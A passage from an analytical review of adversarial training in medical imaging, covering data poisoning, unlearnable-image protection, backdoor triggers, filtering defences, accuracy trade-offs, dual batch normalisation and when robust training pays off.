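| Each image made easier to classify | 61.4 | 63.4 | 86.7 |
| One pattern per class, pushing towards a wrong class | 9.4 | 10.5 | 86.4 |
| One pattern per class, making images easier | 13.6 | 14.4 | 83.2 |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1 | 27.6 | 84.6 |

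With every poison, adversarial training reached an accuracy within 2.4 points of the 85.2% it achieved on clean training data, and with two poisons its accuracy was slightly higher than that. The random patterns are the most worrying attack because the poisoner can generate them in about six seconds without a network, and ordinary training on images with these patterns did no better than guessing. L2C took more than five days of computing and did no more damage.

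If nobody has poisoned the data, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about 9 points with no benefit. The choice of budget also matters, and the developer has to make it without knowing the poisoner's budget. In further tests under the ℓ2 norm, too small a budget left much of the damage in place, while too large a budget lowered accuracy only a little. The best budget was about 0.4 for shared patterns computed on a network, 0.25 for changes computed separately for each image, and 0.1 for random patterns. Adding images known to be clean to the training set also helps.

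### Unlearnable medical images

The medical evidence for this defence comes mostly from researchers who want it to fail. They add faint noise to make medical images unlearnable, and they test adversarial training as a way round the protection. The best-known method is error-minimising noise, which solves

min over θ of E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

This objective differs from Mądry's only in minimizing the inner loss instead of maximizing it. The data owner runs PGD with the sign reversed, so each step makes the image easier to classify.

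#### Classification

*Securing Biomedical Images from Unauthorized Training with Anti-Learning Perturbation* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tests three kinds of noise on medical images: error-minimising noise, a fixed random patch for each class, and changes that push each image towards a wrong class. The paper labels the last kind "AdvT", but it is not adversarial training.

Results varied widely between datasets. Error-minimising noise at 8/255 reduced accuracy from 72.0% to 17.1% on skin lesions, but only from 82.0% to 76.7% on the CheXpert chest X-rays.

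Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Unlearnable Examples*, attribute such failures to the empty background common in medical images, which wastes much of the noise. Their method, SALM, changes only the 10% of pixels with the largest gradients. The table gives a ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on clean test images after ordinary training on protected images.

| Training images | No noise | Class patches | Error-minimising noise | SALM |
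|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue (PathMNIST) | 90.7 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 11.8 |
| Skin lesions (DermaMNIST) | 73.5 | 11.5 | 17.1 | 8.7 |
| Chest X-rays (ChestMNIST) | 94.7 | 63.5 | 78.7 | 27.6 |
| Organs on CT (OrganAMNIST) | 93.5 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 69.0 |

SALM helped most on chest X-rays, but the network still learned a good deal on CT. The figures for the two older kinds of noise are identical to those in Liu's 2023 paper, but the accuracies without noise differ, so the comparison may mix results from separate experiments.

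Sun and colleagues tried light blurring as a countermeasure, which raised accuracy on the protected skin images from 8.7% to 40.6% with one filter, but only to 17.8% and 21.5% with two others. Adversarial training should be a harder test for the poison. An ℓ∞ training budget limits the change to each pixel separately, so changing fewer pixels doesn't take the poison outside it.

#### Segmentation

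Two segmentation studies report results with and without adversarial training, and they seem at first to disagree. Liu and colleagues used Kvasir-SEG, which contains 1,000 endoscopy images with outlined polyps. Their model reached an IoU of 79.8% when trained on images without protective noise. When the images carried error-minimising noise at 8/255, the IoU was 0.0% after ordinary training and 4.5% after adversarial training at 4/255. With noise at 16/255 and adversarial training at 8/255, the IoU was 1.2%. The noise still protected the images almost completely, yet Liu and colleagues concede in their conclusion that "impaired effectiveness derived from adversarial training remains unsettled".

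In both tests, the training budget was only half the noise budget, so Tao's argument did not apply. An unauthorised user could have trained with a larger budget.

*Safeguarding Medical Image Segmentation Datasets against Unauthorized Training* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares methods with equal noise budgets. Its method, UMed, adds noise only inside the region of interest and along its outline, because segmentation networks depend on edges and texture. One small network strengthens the contrast along the edge, and another adds an easily learned texture inside.

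Training a U-Net normally on images protected at 4/255 reduced its Dice score on clean polyp images from 0.818 to 0.002, and on breast tumours in ultrasound from 0.729 to 0.009. Lungs on chest X-rays were harder to protect, with a Dice score of 0.192, because a network can learn their usual position without using the altered edges. A TransUNet, which combines convolutions with a transformer, still reached 0.608 on lungs.

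Lin and colleagues then trained the U-Net adversarially at 4/255 on the protected ultrasound images. The table gives Dice scores on clean test images.

| Noise | Noise budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 4/255 | 0.326 | 0.707 |
| Targeted adversarial | 4/255 | 0.348 | 0.702 |
| Class patterns | 4/255 | 0.342 | 0.722 |
| UMed | 4/255 | 0.009 | 0.719 |
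| UMed | 8/255 | 0.001 | 0.711 |
| UMed | 12/255 | 0.000 | 0.004 |

At equal budgets, adversarial training removed nearly all the protection. The network trained this way on UMed images reached a Dice score of 0.719, 0.010 below a U-Net trained normally on unprotected images. Lightly blurring the images before training restored much less performance, giving a score of 0.488. Lin and colleagues did not report results for a U-Net adversarially trained on unprotected images, so the remaining gap could come from the noise or from the training method.

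Adversarial training at 4/255 also defeated UMed at 8/255, although it had hardly worked against Liu's noise when the training budget was also half the noise budget. UMed leaves most of the image unchanged and often uses less than the full budget inside the lesion, which may explain part of the difference. The two studies also used different images and noise. The drop from 0.711 to 0.004 when the noise budget rose to 12/255 is surprisingly abrupt, and repeated training runs would show whether it happens consistently.

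Lin and colleagues present the larger budgets as a way to make the protection more robust, although the noise becomes more visible. But the unauthorised user can also raise the budget for adversarial training. He can train models at 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255 and keep the one that does best on a few clean images from another source.

#### Protection or sabotage

Each of these recoveries means that the data owner's protection failed. Sun and colleagues point out that medical images need expensive expert labels, and that fear of commercial use discourages researchers from publishing the images. Patients may also have agreed to research but not to training a commercial product. If added noise could make published images useless for training models but leave them useful for teaching, institutions might share more of them.

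The same recovery benefits a hospital that collects training images from outside, because the hospital can't tell whether faint noise comes from an owner protecting their rights or from someone who wants its model to fail. Even noise added for protection can do harm if someone copies the images without a warning about the noise and an authorised researcher trains a diagnostic model on them.

Noise offers weak protection in any case. As Sun and colleagues note, the owner can't change the images after publishing them, so the protection has to withstand every training method invented later. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, found that networks learn both the image and the noise early in training, before the noise dominates. They report that a training schedule based on this finding defeated all the leading protection methods of the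 time.

Newer noise may be harder to remove. *ARMOR* (2025) reports some resistance to adversarial training on everyday images, and *VoxShield* (2026) extends the idea to 3D scans by disturbing the relation between neighbouring slices. Whether such noise will remain effective is still unsettled. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) lists work on provably unlearnable data and a 2026 paper on how pretrained networks learn despite the noise. A hospital that wants to control who trains on its scans should rely on access agreements and use noise only as an extra obstacle.

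### Why some poisons survive

The simplest reason adversarial training can fail against poisoned data is a training budget that is too small, as with UMed at 12/255. A poisoner can also use changes that a per-pixel budget doesn't cover, such as a shift, or attach wrong labels, a case Tao's theorem excludes.

A poison can do damage even within the budget. The theorem guarantees only that the loss on clean images is no higher than the adversarial loss on poisoned ones, so the guarantee is weak if the poison keeps the adversarial loss high. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) also cites a 2023 conference paper with a title about whether adversarial training is "really a silver bullet" against poisoning.

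A stronger cue might be a pixel that is 12 grey levels above the midpoint in sick patients and 12 below it in healthy ones. Adversarial training on clean images with a budget of 8 levels would keep this cue, because an attack can reduce it only to 4. If a poisoner first moves both groups 8 levels towards the midpoint, only 4 levels remain on each side. An attack of 8 levels during training can then reverse the cue, so the network learns to ignore a pixel that would have been reliable on clean images, even though the poison stayed within the training budget.

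This poison makes the two diagnoses look more alike, whereas most of Tao's attacks add or reverse faint patterns found by an ordinary network. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on such patterns, so those attacks were relatively easy to resist. A convincing medical test would include poisons computed against an adversarially trained network, just as tests of other defences include attacks adapted to them.

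### Backdoors

In experiments published in 2020, Weng and co-workers found that adversarial training may strengthen backdoors, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge this earlier result.

The linear model suggests why. Suppose the poisoner's trigger is a small square that makes a few pixels 150 grey levels brighter. PGD at 8/255 can darken the square by 8 levels and brighten the same pixels by 8 in images without it. The remaining difference of 134 levels is still an almost perfect clue to the label the poisoner wants. The same two shifts turn a faint anatomical difference of 10 levels into −6. Adversarial training therefore teaches the network to rely less on the anatomy, while the trigger still predicts the poisoner's label.

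The result should depend on whether the changes made to images in training can cancel the trigger. If the trigger is a faint 5/255 pattern spread over the whole image, PGD at 8/255 can erase it, so the network can't rely on it. If the trigger is a bright square, the developer needs to train with changes that look like bright squares.

Geiping and colleagues tested this by pasting patches onto the training images. The attacker had added a 4-by-4-pixel trigger, either a noisy checkerboard or a small Firefox logo, to 5% of the CIFAR-10 images. The table shows how often the trigger worked, in per cent.

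| Defence | Checkerboard | Logo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 79.7 |
| Filter: spectral signatures | 68.6 | 83.9 |
| Filter: activation clustering | 79.7 | 86.8 |
| Patches of random noise | 29.8 | 66.1 |
| Patches optimised to do the most harm | 62.7 | 79.9 |
| Patches cut from other training images | 25.8 | 25.6 |

Noise patches protected well against the checkerboard trigger, which resembles noise, but poorly against the logo. Patches from other photographs worked against both triggers, lowered clean accuracy by only about half a point, and added no training time. Searching for the worst possible patch took six hours and helped little, probably because that search is hard to do well.

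A backdoor that works a quarter of the time is still dangerous in a hospital. Pasting in patches from other scans also has a medical drawback, since a patch from a sick patient can carry part of a lesion into an image labelled healthy. Small patches would reduce that risk. The method takes little enough compute to try on the poisoned chest X-rays that Tamang used, where the trigger was a similar small square.

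### Filtering images and limiting outliers

Tamang's own study, published in 2026, instead looks for the poisoned images. It combines the two filters from Geiping's tables, which both examine the features a trained network computes for the images in each class. One, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which these features vary most and flags the images that lie furthest along it. The other, activation clustering, groups images with similar features and treats a small separate group as suspicious.

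Filtering leaves the training method unchanged, and a doctor can review the flagged images, but its success depends heavily on the attack. In Geiping's results, two filters stopped every feature-collision attack but failed against both patch triggers, where they also reduced clean accuracy from about 92% to between 77% and 81%. Filters do not help against unlearnable datasets, because every image carries noise and removing them all would leave nothing to train on. An attacker who knows the filter can also design poisons whose features look ordinary.

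Hospitals that train a model jointly often keep their images and share only proposed changes to the weights. Nobody can then inspect all the images, but a coordinator can limit the influence of unusual proposals, for example by using the median instead of the average. Suppose five hospitals propose to change a weight by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 1.00. The average is 0.216, almost entirely because of the last hospital, while the median is 0.02. Using the median limits the damage from one poisoned hospital without adversarial training, though an attacker could still do damage slowly by keeping proposals close to everyone else's. The median can also suppress useful changes from an honest hospital with unusual patients, such as a children's hospital in a group that mostly treats adults.

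## The cost in clean accuracy and attempts to reduce it

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images, which are nearly all the images a hospital handles. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, networks trained with PGD-AT, TRADES, MART or HAT lost 2.5 to 10.4 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images in the tasks with three or four diagnoses.

### Faint patterns that predict the diagnosis

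The main explanation, proposed by Andrew Ilyas and co-workers, is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns that an attacker can flip, so the network loses the information those patterns carry.

The loss can be large even if each pattern is very weak. Suppose 400 pixels are on average 1 grey level above a midpoint in sick patients and 1 below it in healthy ones, and each varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 10 levels. A single pixel gives the right diagnosis 54% of the time. The sum of all 400 pixels is on average 400 levels on the correct side, with a standard deviation of 200, so it is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 2 levels can move that average to 400 levels on the wrong side, and the sum is then right only 2.3% of the time.

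Suppose there is also one strong sign, such as a visible mass, that gives the right answer in 85% of patients and barely changes under such an attack. A robust network has to rely on the strong sign, which lowers its clean accuracy by nearly 13 points. Real pixels are not independent, so the example only illustrates the mechanism.

Mouton and colleagues tested in 2026 whether medical images contain such patterns. They used five tasks from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images, and adapted an experiment by Ilyas and co-workers:

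1. Train a network normally and keep the training images it classifies correctly.
2. Pick a random class for each image.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255 to push the image into that class.
4. Label the altered image with the random class.
5. Train a new network on these images, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a radiologist, the new training set looks like the old one with mostly wrong labels. An X-ray that plainly shows pneumonia may be labeled "healthy". Only the faint patterns, which PGD has switched, match the labels, so a network that does better than chance on the real test images must have learned from those patterns.

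The new networks did much better than chance on all five tasks. Balanced accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST, which has nine types of bowel tissue, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, a two-class chest X-ray task, balanced accuracy was 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is strong evidence that the patterns exist and predict the labels, but some of them may not be biological. A trace of how one laboratory stained or compressed its slides would pass the same test if it correlated with the diagnosis. If the network stopped using such traces, its accuracy on MedMNIST would fall, but it would not perform worse at another hospital.

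### Lower accuracy on clean images, higher on corrupted ones

Mouton and colleagues then trained robust networks with TRADES at ε = 4/255. They also tested every network on MedMNIST-C, which contains the same test images with changes such as blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and altered contrast. The table gives balanced accuracies in per cent for the two tasks with the clearest trade-off. OctMNIST consists of cross-sections of the retina.

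| Test images | PathMNIST, ordinary | PathMNIST, robust | OctMNIST, ordinary | OctMNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.55 | 76.08 | 82.90 | 72.60 |
| Corrupted (average) | 24.89 | 45.78 | 27.72 | 60.90 |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 0 | 57.45 | 0 | 59.00 |

Across the five tasks, robust training lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points, but in most tasks it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. Under AutoAttack, the robust networks' accuracy on the other three tasks fell from 83.68% to 73.85% (PneumoniaMNIST), from 73.71% to 67.88% (organs on CT) and from 74.75% to 64.79% (breast ultrasound), while the ordinary networks' accuracy again fell to about zero.

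PneumoniaMNIST was the exception, because robust training did not give the best result on its corrupted images. Even the network trained only on faint patterns did well on them. One possible reason is that a faint pattern can still cover a large area. If pneumonia brightens much of the lung by a few grey levels, an attacker can cancel the change at 4/255, but blur leaves it in place and random noise averages out over the many pixels.

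Doubling ε to 8/255 lowered the robust networks' clean accuracy slightly further but did not change the overall pattern. Developers can therefore preserve a little more clean accuracy by choosing a smaller ε, though this gives less protection.

Mouton and colleagues note that their corruptions are artificial and that they tested only classification, using one type of convolutional network on images of 32 by 32 pixels. They also did not train any network on the corruptions themselves, though doing so could narrow the gap. That comparison matters most in practice, because a hospital worried about blurry scans could add blurred images to the training set, which takes far less computation than PGD.

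### Separate normalisation for attacked images

By contrast, *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Tianyu Han and co-workers, 2021) reports no significant loss of accuracy if the dataset is large and the network normalises attacked and unaltered images separately.

Batch normalisation takes an internal value z and replaces it with

γ · (z − μ)/σ + β

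Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z over the training images, and γ and β are weights that the network learns. Suppose z averages 10 on unaltered images and 14 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 4 on the attacked ones. After training on attacked images only, the layer subtracts 14 and divides by 4. A typical unaltered image then produces −1, but the next layer was trained on values that average 0. Similar errors occur throughout the network.

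Dual batch normalisation keeps two sets of these layers and shares all the other weights. The training objective is

min over θ′, γ, γ′ of E[ L(x, y; θ′, γ) + max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ′, γ′) ]

The shared weights are θ′, while γ stands for the normalisation layers that process unaltered images and γ′ for those that process attacked ones.

Han and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.005, about 1.3 grey levels. With a single set of batch-normalization layers, AUC fell significantly on two small datasets (3,081 knee MRI slices and 6,691 lung CT patches) and fell less on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert. With two sets, AUC did not differ significantly from ordinary training on any of the three datasets.

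The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was no difference, because the CheXpert test set had only 202 scans and Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001. The preprint's supplement gives the AUC for each disease as a percentage.

| Finding | Ordinary | Robust, dual normalisation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 79.8 | 85.3 | +5.5 |
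| Fluid around the lung | 91.2 | 93.1 | +1.9 |
| Consolidation | 91.8 | 93.6 | +1.8 |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 80.8 | 81.8 | +1.0 |
| Fluid in the lung | 93.7 | 92.7 | −1.0 |
| Pneumonia | 85.7 | 79.4 | −6.3 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 86.5 | 79.1 | −7.4 |

The average over the seven findings fell by only 0.6 points, which supports the claim that the overall loss is small, but two findings had large losses. For pneumothorax, one of the two, Han and colleagues report p = 0.33, although their 95% confidence intervals for the two networks don't overlap, so at least one of these calculations looks wrong. The test set was also too small to measure this loss well. The ordinary network found 71.4% of pneumothorax cases and the robust one 56.9%, which fits about five and four of seven patients, respectively.

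The networks were also tested on 22,433 X-rays from ChestX-ray8, collected at another institution. The network with dual normalisation performed almost as well as the ordinary one and better than the network with a single set of normalisation layers. It was slightly worse than the ordinary network at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lung and collapsed lung tissue, so the 5.5-point gain for enlarged hearts on CheXpert did not carry over.

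#### Which layers should a new image use?

During training, the developer knows which images are attacked, but a hospital doesn't, so it has to use the same set of layers for every scan. If it chooses the layers for unaltered images, it keeps the clean accuracy but may lose much of the robustness.

Some of the evidence from Han and colleagues suggests that the path for unaltered images may have kept its accuracy because it gained less of the protection. In a small network with one hidden layer, stronger attacks during training pushed the scaling parameter γ towards zero for attacked images but left it unchanged for unaltered ones. A smaller γ weakens the effect of a changed pixel on the output, so some of the robustness comes from layers that unaltered images bypass. Raising the attack budget in training from 0.005 to 0.04 also had little effect on clean performance, whereas ordinary adversarial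 training usually reduces it more at larger budgets.

Han and colleagues showed that switching normalisation layers changes how steeply the loss rises around an image, even with the shared weights held fixed. A fair test would attack the network through the normalisation layers used for unaltered images and report both clean and robust accuracy with those layers. Until someone does this on full-size scans, the evidence that dual normalisation can produce an accurate network or a robust one will be stronger than the evidence that it can produce a single network that is both.

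### Mixed batches and a feature penalty

In *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, Hao, Arefan and colleagues (2024) tested several remedies, including separate normalisation, on mammograms. They used 4,346 images from 1,284 women at one hospital and 5,202 images from 1,775 women in the public Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD). They fine-tuned the last layers of a VGG16 network pretrained on everyday photographs.

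Their own method, ARFL, adds a term to the loss on batches that are half unaltered and half attacked. For unaltered images, the term is

−λ · average of sigmoid( |f · y| )

Here f is the value at one position in the last convolutional layer, y is +1 for cancer and −1 otherwise, and λ is 10. The aim is to reward features that correlate strongly with the label. The table gives the AUC in per cent, first on unaltered images and then under PGD attack.

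| Training | Hospital | CMMD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.2 → 58.8 | 64.9 → 41.5 |
| Attacked images only | 61.7 → 56.9 | 45.5 → 43.7 |
| Half attacked, half unaltered | 65.7 → 59.6 | 67.8 → 66.3 |
| Half and half, with ARFL | 69.3 → 67.8 | 68.8 → 67.3 |
| Separate normalisation | 54.1 → 54.7 | 54.7 → 55.5 |
| TRADES | 63.7 → 63.2 | 64.8 → 61.9 |

On CMMD, mixing unaltered and attacked images accounts for nearly all the improvement. ARFL adds one point, less than the spread of about 3 points between repeated runs. On the hospital's images, ARFL adds 3.6 points without an attack and 8.2 under one, but AUC under attack varied by 9.4 points between runs without ARFL. The mixing ratio is also worth tuning, since 50% unaltered images worked best on the hospital's images and 75% worked best on CMMD.

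The added term probably doesn't work as Hao and colleagues intended. Because y is always +1 or −1, |f · y| equals |f|, so the label has no effect. As written, the term rewards large feature values whether or not they predict cancer.

The attack was also very weak, with an ε of 0.0001, which is about a fortieth of a grey level on an 8-bit scale and a hundredth of the ε used in training. These results are therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks at 1/255 or more. An AUC below 70% would also be too low for screening even without an attack.

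Separate normalisation did worst on the hospital's images and was barely better than chance on both sets. Hao and colleagues attribute this to not knowing which layers to use for a test image. The X-ray study had the same problem, but here the AUC on unaltered images was only 54.1%, compared with 69.2% for ordinary training, which is such a large drop that the fine-tuning itself may have failed.

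### Training on contrast changes and attacks together

RTDA, which Martínez-Martínez and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to make one network resist attacks and changes in image quality without giving up clean accuracy. Its loss is

L(f(x + δ), y) + λ · JSD( f(x), f(g(x)), f(x + δ) )

The function g distorts the image at random, for instance by raising its contrast. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the model's outputs for the original, distorted and attacked images are from their average. If these outputs are disease probabilities of 0.88, 0.70 and 0.24, their average is 0.61 and the divergence is 0.16. The divergence would be zero if all three agreed.

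An earlier method, RobustAugMix, used the same divergence but computed the first term on the unaltered image. RTDA computes that term on the attacked image, so the network must learn to diagnose attacked images correctly as well as give consistent answers.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained five networks per method on each of three datasets:

- **Chest X-rays.** On 6,432 images of COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs, no method that used attacked images reduced clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training was 3 to 5 points more accurate than RTDA under the stronger attacks.
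- **Mammograms.** On 9,173 images with or without cancer, RTDA was the most robust method up to ε = 8. Plain adversarial training was at most about 5 points more accurate than ordinary training at most budgets.
- **Lung ultrasound.** On 3,119 frames from 195 videos, plain adversarial training did lower clean accuracy, and RTDA lowered it a little too. RTDA kept more than 70% accuracy under the strongest attack, while RobustAugMix fell to around 30%.

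Neither dataset size nor budget explains why clean accuracy fell on ultrasound images but not on X-rays. The X-ray dataset was about as small as the set of lung CT patches on which Han's network lost accuracy, and the budget was smaller for ultrasound than for X-rays.

How the ultrasound frames were split may matter more. Neighbouring frames of a video look nearly alike, so if frames from one video ended up in both the training and test sets, an ordinary network could recognise the video from its faint grain and score well without recognising the disease. Adversarial training would remove that advantage, and the drop in clean accuracy would be an artefact of the test. Splitting the data by patient would show whether this happened.

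Networks given plain adversarial training remained sensitive to contrast. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 or 0. The scores of ordinary and adversarially trained networks were much higher, and so worse, on high-contrast X-rays than on unaltered X-rays, while RTDA's stayed low. But RTDA's training included high-contrast images, so this did not test it on an unseen shift. A simple method that used only contrast changes in training handled those changes better than RTDA on the X-rays and mammograms.

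### Why corruptions and contrast give different answers

Adversarial training helped Mouton's networks on corrupted images but did not protect the networks in the RTDA study from a change in contrast. The two studies differ in at least four ways that could explain the different results.

The most likely reason is the type of corruption. Noise and JPEG compression mostly disturb fine detail, which a robust network has learned to ignore. Changing contrast shifts the pixel values of whole regions together, and by large amounts. For example, raising contrast by half around a mid-grey of 128 darkens a pixel by 34 levels, from 60 to 26. Mouton and colleagues averaged over all corruptions, so large gains on noise could hide a poor result on contrast.

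The training budgets also differed. Mouton's ℓ∞ limit allowed every pixel to change by up to 4 grey levels, whereas the probable ℓ2 limits in the RTDA study allowed a far smaller average change per pixel for mammograms and ultrasound. Image size may matter too, since Mouton's small images had already lost most of their fine detail.

Finally, the studies used different measures. For a sick patient, a predicted disease probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the Brier score and a probability of 0.6 adds 0.16, although both may lead to the same correct diagnosis. A network that becomes less confident at high contrast can therefore have a much worse Brier score without making more errors.

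Neither study tested images from another hospital. Han's external X-ray test used such images, and adversarial training brought no gain there. The corruption results justify testing robust networks on real scanner changes, but they don't yet show that such networks generalize better across hospitals. Reporting Mouton's results separately for each corruption would be an easy first step.

### Clearer explanations as compensation

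Lower accuracy might be acceptable if doctors could better understand the network's decisions. A saliency map colours each pixel by how strongly changing it would affect the loss. For an ordinary network, the map often looks like noise, as one would expect if the network uses faint patterns scattered over the image.

Adversarial training should make these maps cleaner. A small attack raises the loss roughly in proportion to the sum of the absolute gradients, so training against it pushes most gradients towards zero and leaves those at the pixels that matter most.

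Han and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate the maps for 100 images of each type. A score of 0 meant no relation to the disease, and 5 meant the map pointed clearly to it.

| Images | Ordinary | Robust, single normalisation | Robust, dual normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement is large, and training with random noise did not reproduce it. When one radiologist separately rated X-ray maps, networks trained on noisy images scored 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training. But the best average, 2.69, lies between "doubtful" and "definite partial" correlation on the radiologists' scale. Han and colleagues also say it's an open question whether such maps improve diagnosis.

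An attacker can also target the explanation. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, altered images so that the pixels ranked most important in the explanation lost their importance while the diagnosis stayed the same. They tested ten explanation methods on three medical datasets and found many of them unstable, even under changes too small to see. A doctor who used such an explanation to choose a biopsy site could choose the wrong place even when the diagnosis was right.

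Adversarial training may help here because it flattens the gradients from which many maps are computed. Mouton and colleagues show a CT slice of a kidney on which an attack barely changed a robust network's map but markedly changed an ordinary network's map. This example is a single image, and the attack targeted the diagnosis. Running Repetto's attack on robust networks would be a better test.

### Which patients bear the cost

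An average loss of a few points can be concentrated in a few diseases. In Han's X-ray results, AUC fell by 6 to 7 points for pneumonia and pneumothorax but rose for four other findings. Han and colleagues suggest that pneumonia got worse because only 2.4% of the CheXpert images are definitely positive for it, and robust training needs more examples. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because consolidation improved even though the preprint lists fewer cases of it than of pneumothorax.

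The faint-pattern account suggests another reason. A pneumothorax may appear as little more than a thin line at the edge of the lung, while an enlarged heart changes a broad outline. If adversarial training discards subtle signs first, accuracy will fall most for diseases that are hard to see, where a doctor would most want help. Han's figures can only suggest this, because the test set has so few cases.

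Robust training could also reduce accuracy more for some groups of patients than for others. *CheXclusion* (2020) examined ordinary chest X-ray classifiers and warned that high overall accuracy can conceal a lower rate of correct diagnoses among sick patients of one race, age group or type of insurance. Suppose robust training lowers accuracy by 2 points for nine-tenths of patients and by 20 points for the remaining tenth. The average loss of 3.8 points looks tolerable, but the software has become much worse for the smaller group. This could happen if a group is rare in the training data or if the visible signs of disease are weaker in its images.

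Adversarial training could also narrow such gaps. Networks can learn a patient's race, age or sex from an X-ray and use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that ordinary image augmentation on 194,359 chest X-rays reduced the differences in error rate by 5.45% between racial groups, 13.94% between age groups and 22.22% between the sexes. If these shortcuts depend on faint patterns, training on attacked images might remove them too. Developers can easily check either possibility by reporting clean and robust accuracy for each disease and group.

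### When the trade pays off

Whether a lower clean accuracy is worth accepting depends on how many images an attacker alters. The best defended skin-lesion network in Dong and colleagues' benchmark lost 4.4 points on unaltered images and gained 34.7 under AutoAttack at 8/255. If q is the share of attacked images, robust training raises average accuracy only if

q × 34.7 > (1 − q) × 4.4

This gives q > 4.4/39.1, or about 11%. If an attacker altered 10 images in 1,000, the robust network would classify about 3 more of those correctly but misclassify about 44 more of the other 990. The same calculation works for corrupted images.

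| Task | Loss on unaltered images | Gain on altered images | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, AutoAttack | 4.4 | 34.7 | 11% |
| OctMNIST, AutoAttack | 10.3 | 59.0 | 15% |
| PathMNIST, AutoAttack | 12.5 | 57.5 | 18% |
| OctMNIST, corruptions | 10.3 | 33.2 | 24% |
| PathMNIST, corruptions | 12.5 | 20.9 | 37% |

No hospital is known to receive anything close to 11% attacked images. Poor image quality is far more common and might affect a quarter of the scans at a clinic with old equipment. For such a clinic, poor image quality could be a better reason for robust training than attacks are, unless training on ordinary distortions gives the same benefit with less loss of clean accuracy.

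The break-even share is much lower when clean performance barely drops. The U-Net that outlined lungs lost 0.007 in Dice score on clean images and gained 0.614 under attack at 8/255, so its break-even share is about 1%. Reducing the drop in clean performance therefore strengthens the case for adversarial training more than a few extra points of robustness would. The increasing-margin method for segmentation aims to reduce this drop.

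Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight, regardless of the harm it does. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) points out that calling an ill patient healthy can delay treatment, whereas a false alarm often leads only to another examination. If most of the 44 extra errors were missed melanomas, hardly any gain under attack could justify them. But if an error under attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share for skin lesions would fall from 11% to 1.3%.

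Attackers also choose which images to alter. A clinic that wants to defraud an insurer will pick the ones that bring in money, so a tiny share of attacked images can account for a large share of the losses. The insurer could use a robust network for images from outside, while the hospital keeps the more accurate network for images that come directly from its own scanner.

The defence is also weaker when the attacker can choose among several images. The robust skin-lesion network resists the attack on 34.7% of images, which gives some protection when the target is one particular patient's image. But a fraudster who needs only one success can try five images, and at least one attack will succeed 99.5% of the time if the outcomes are independent.
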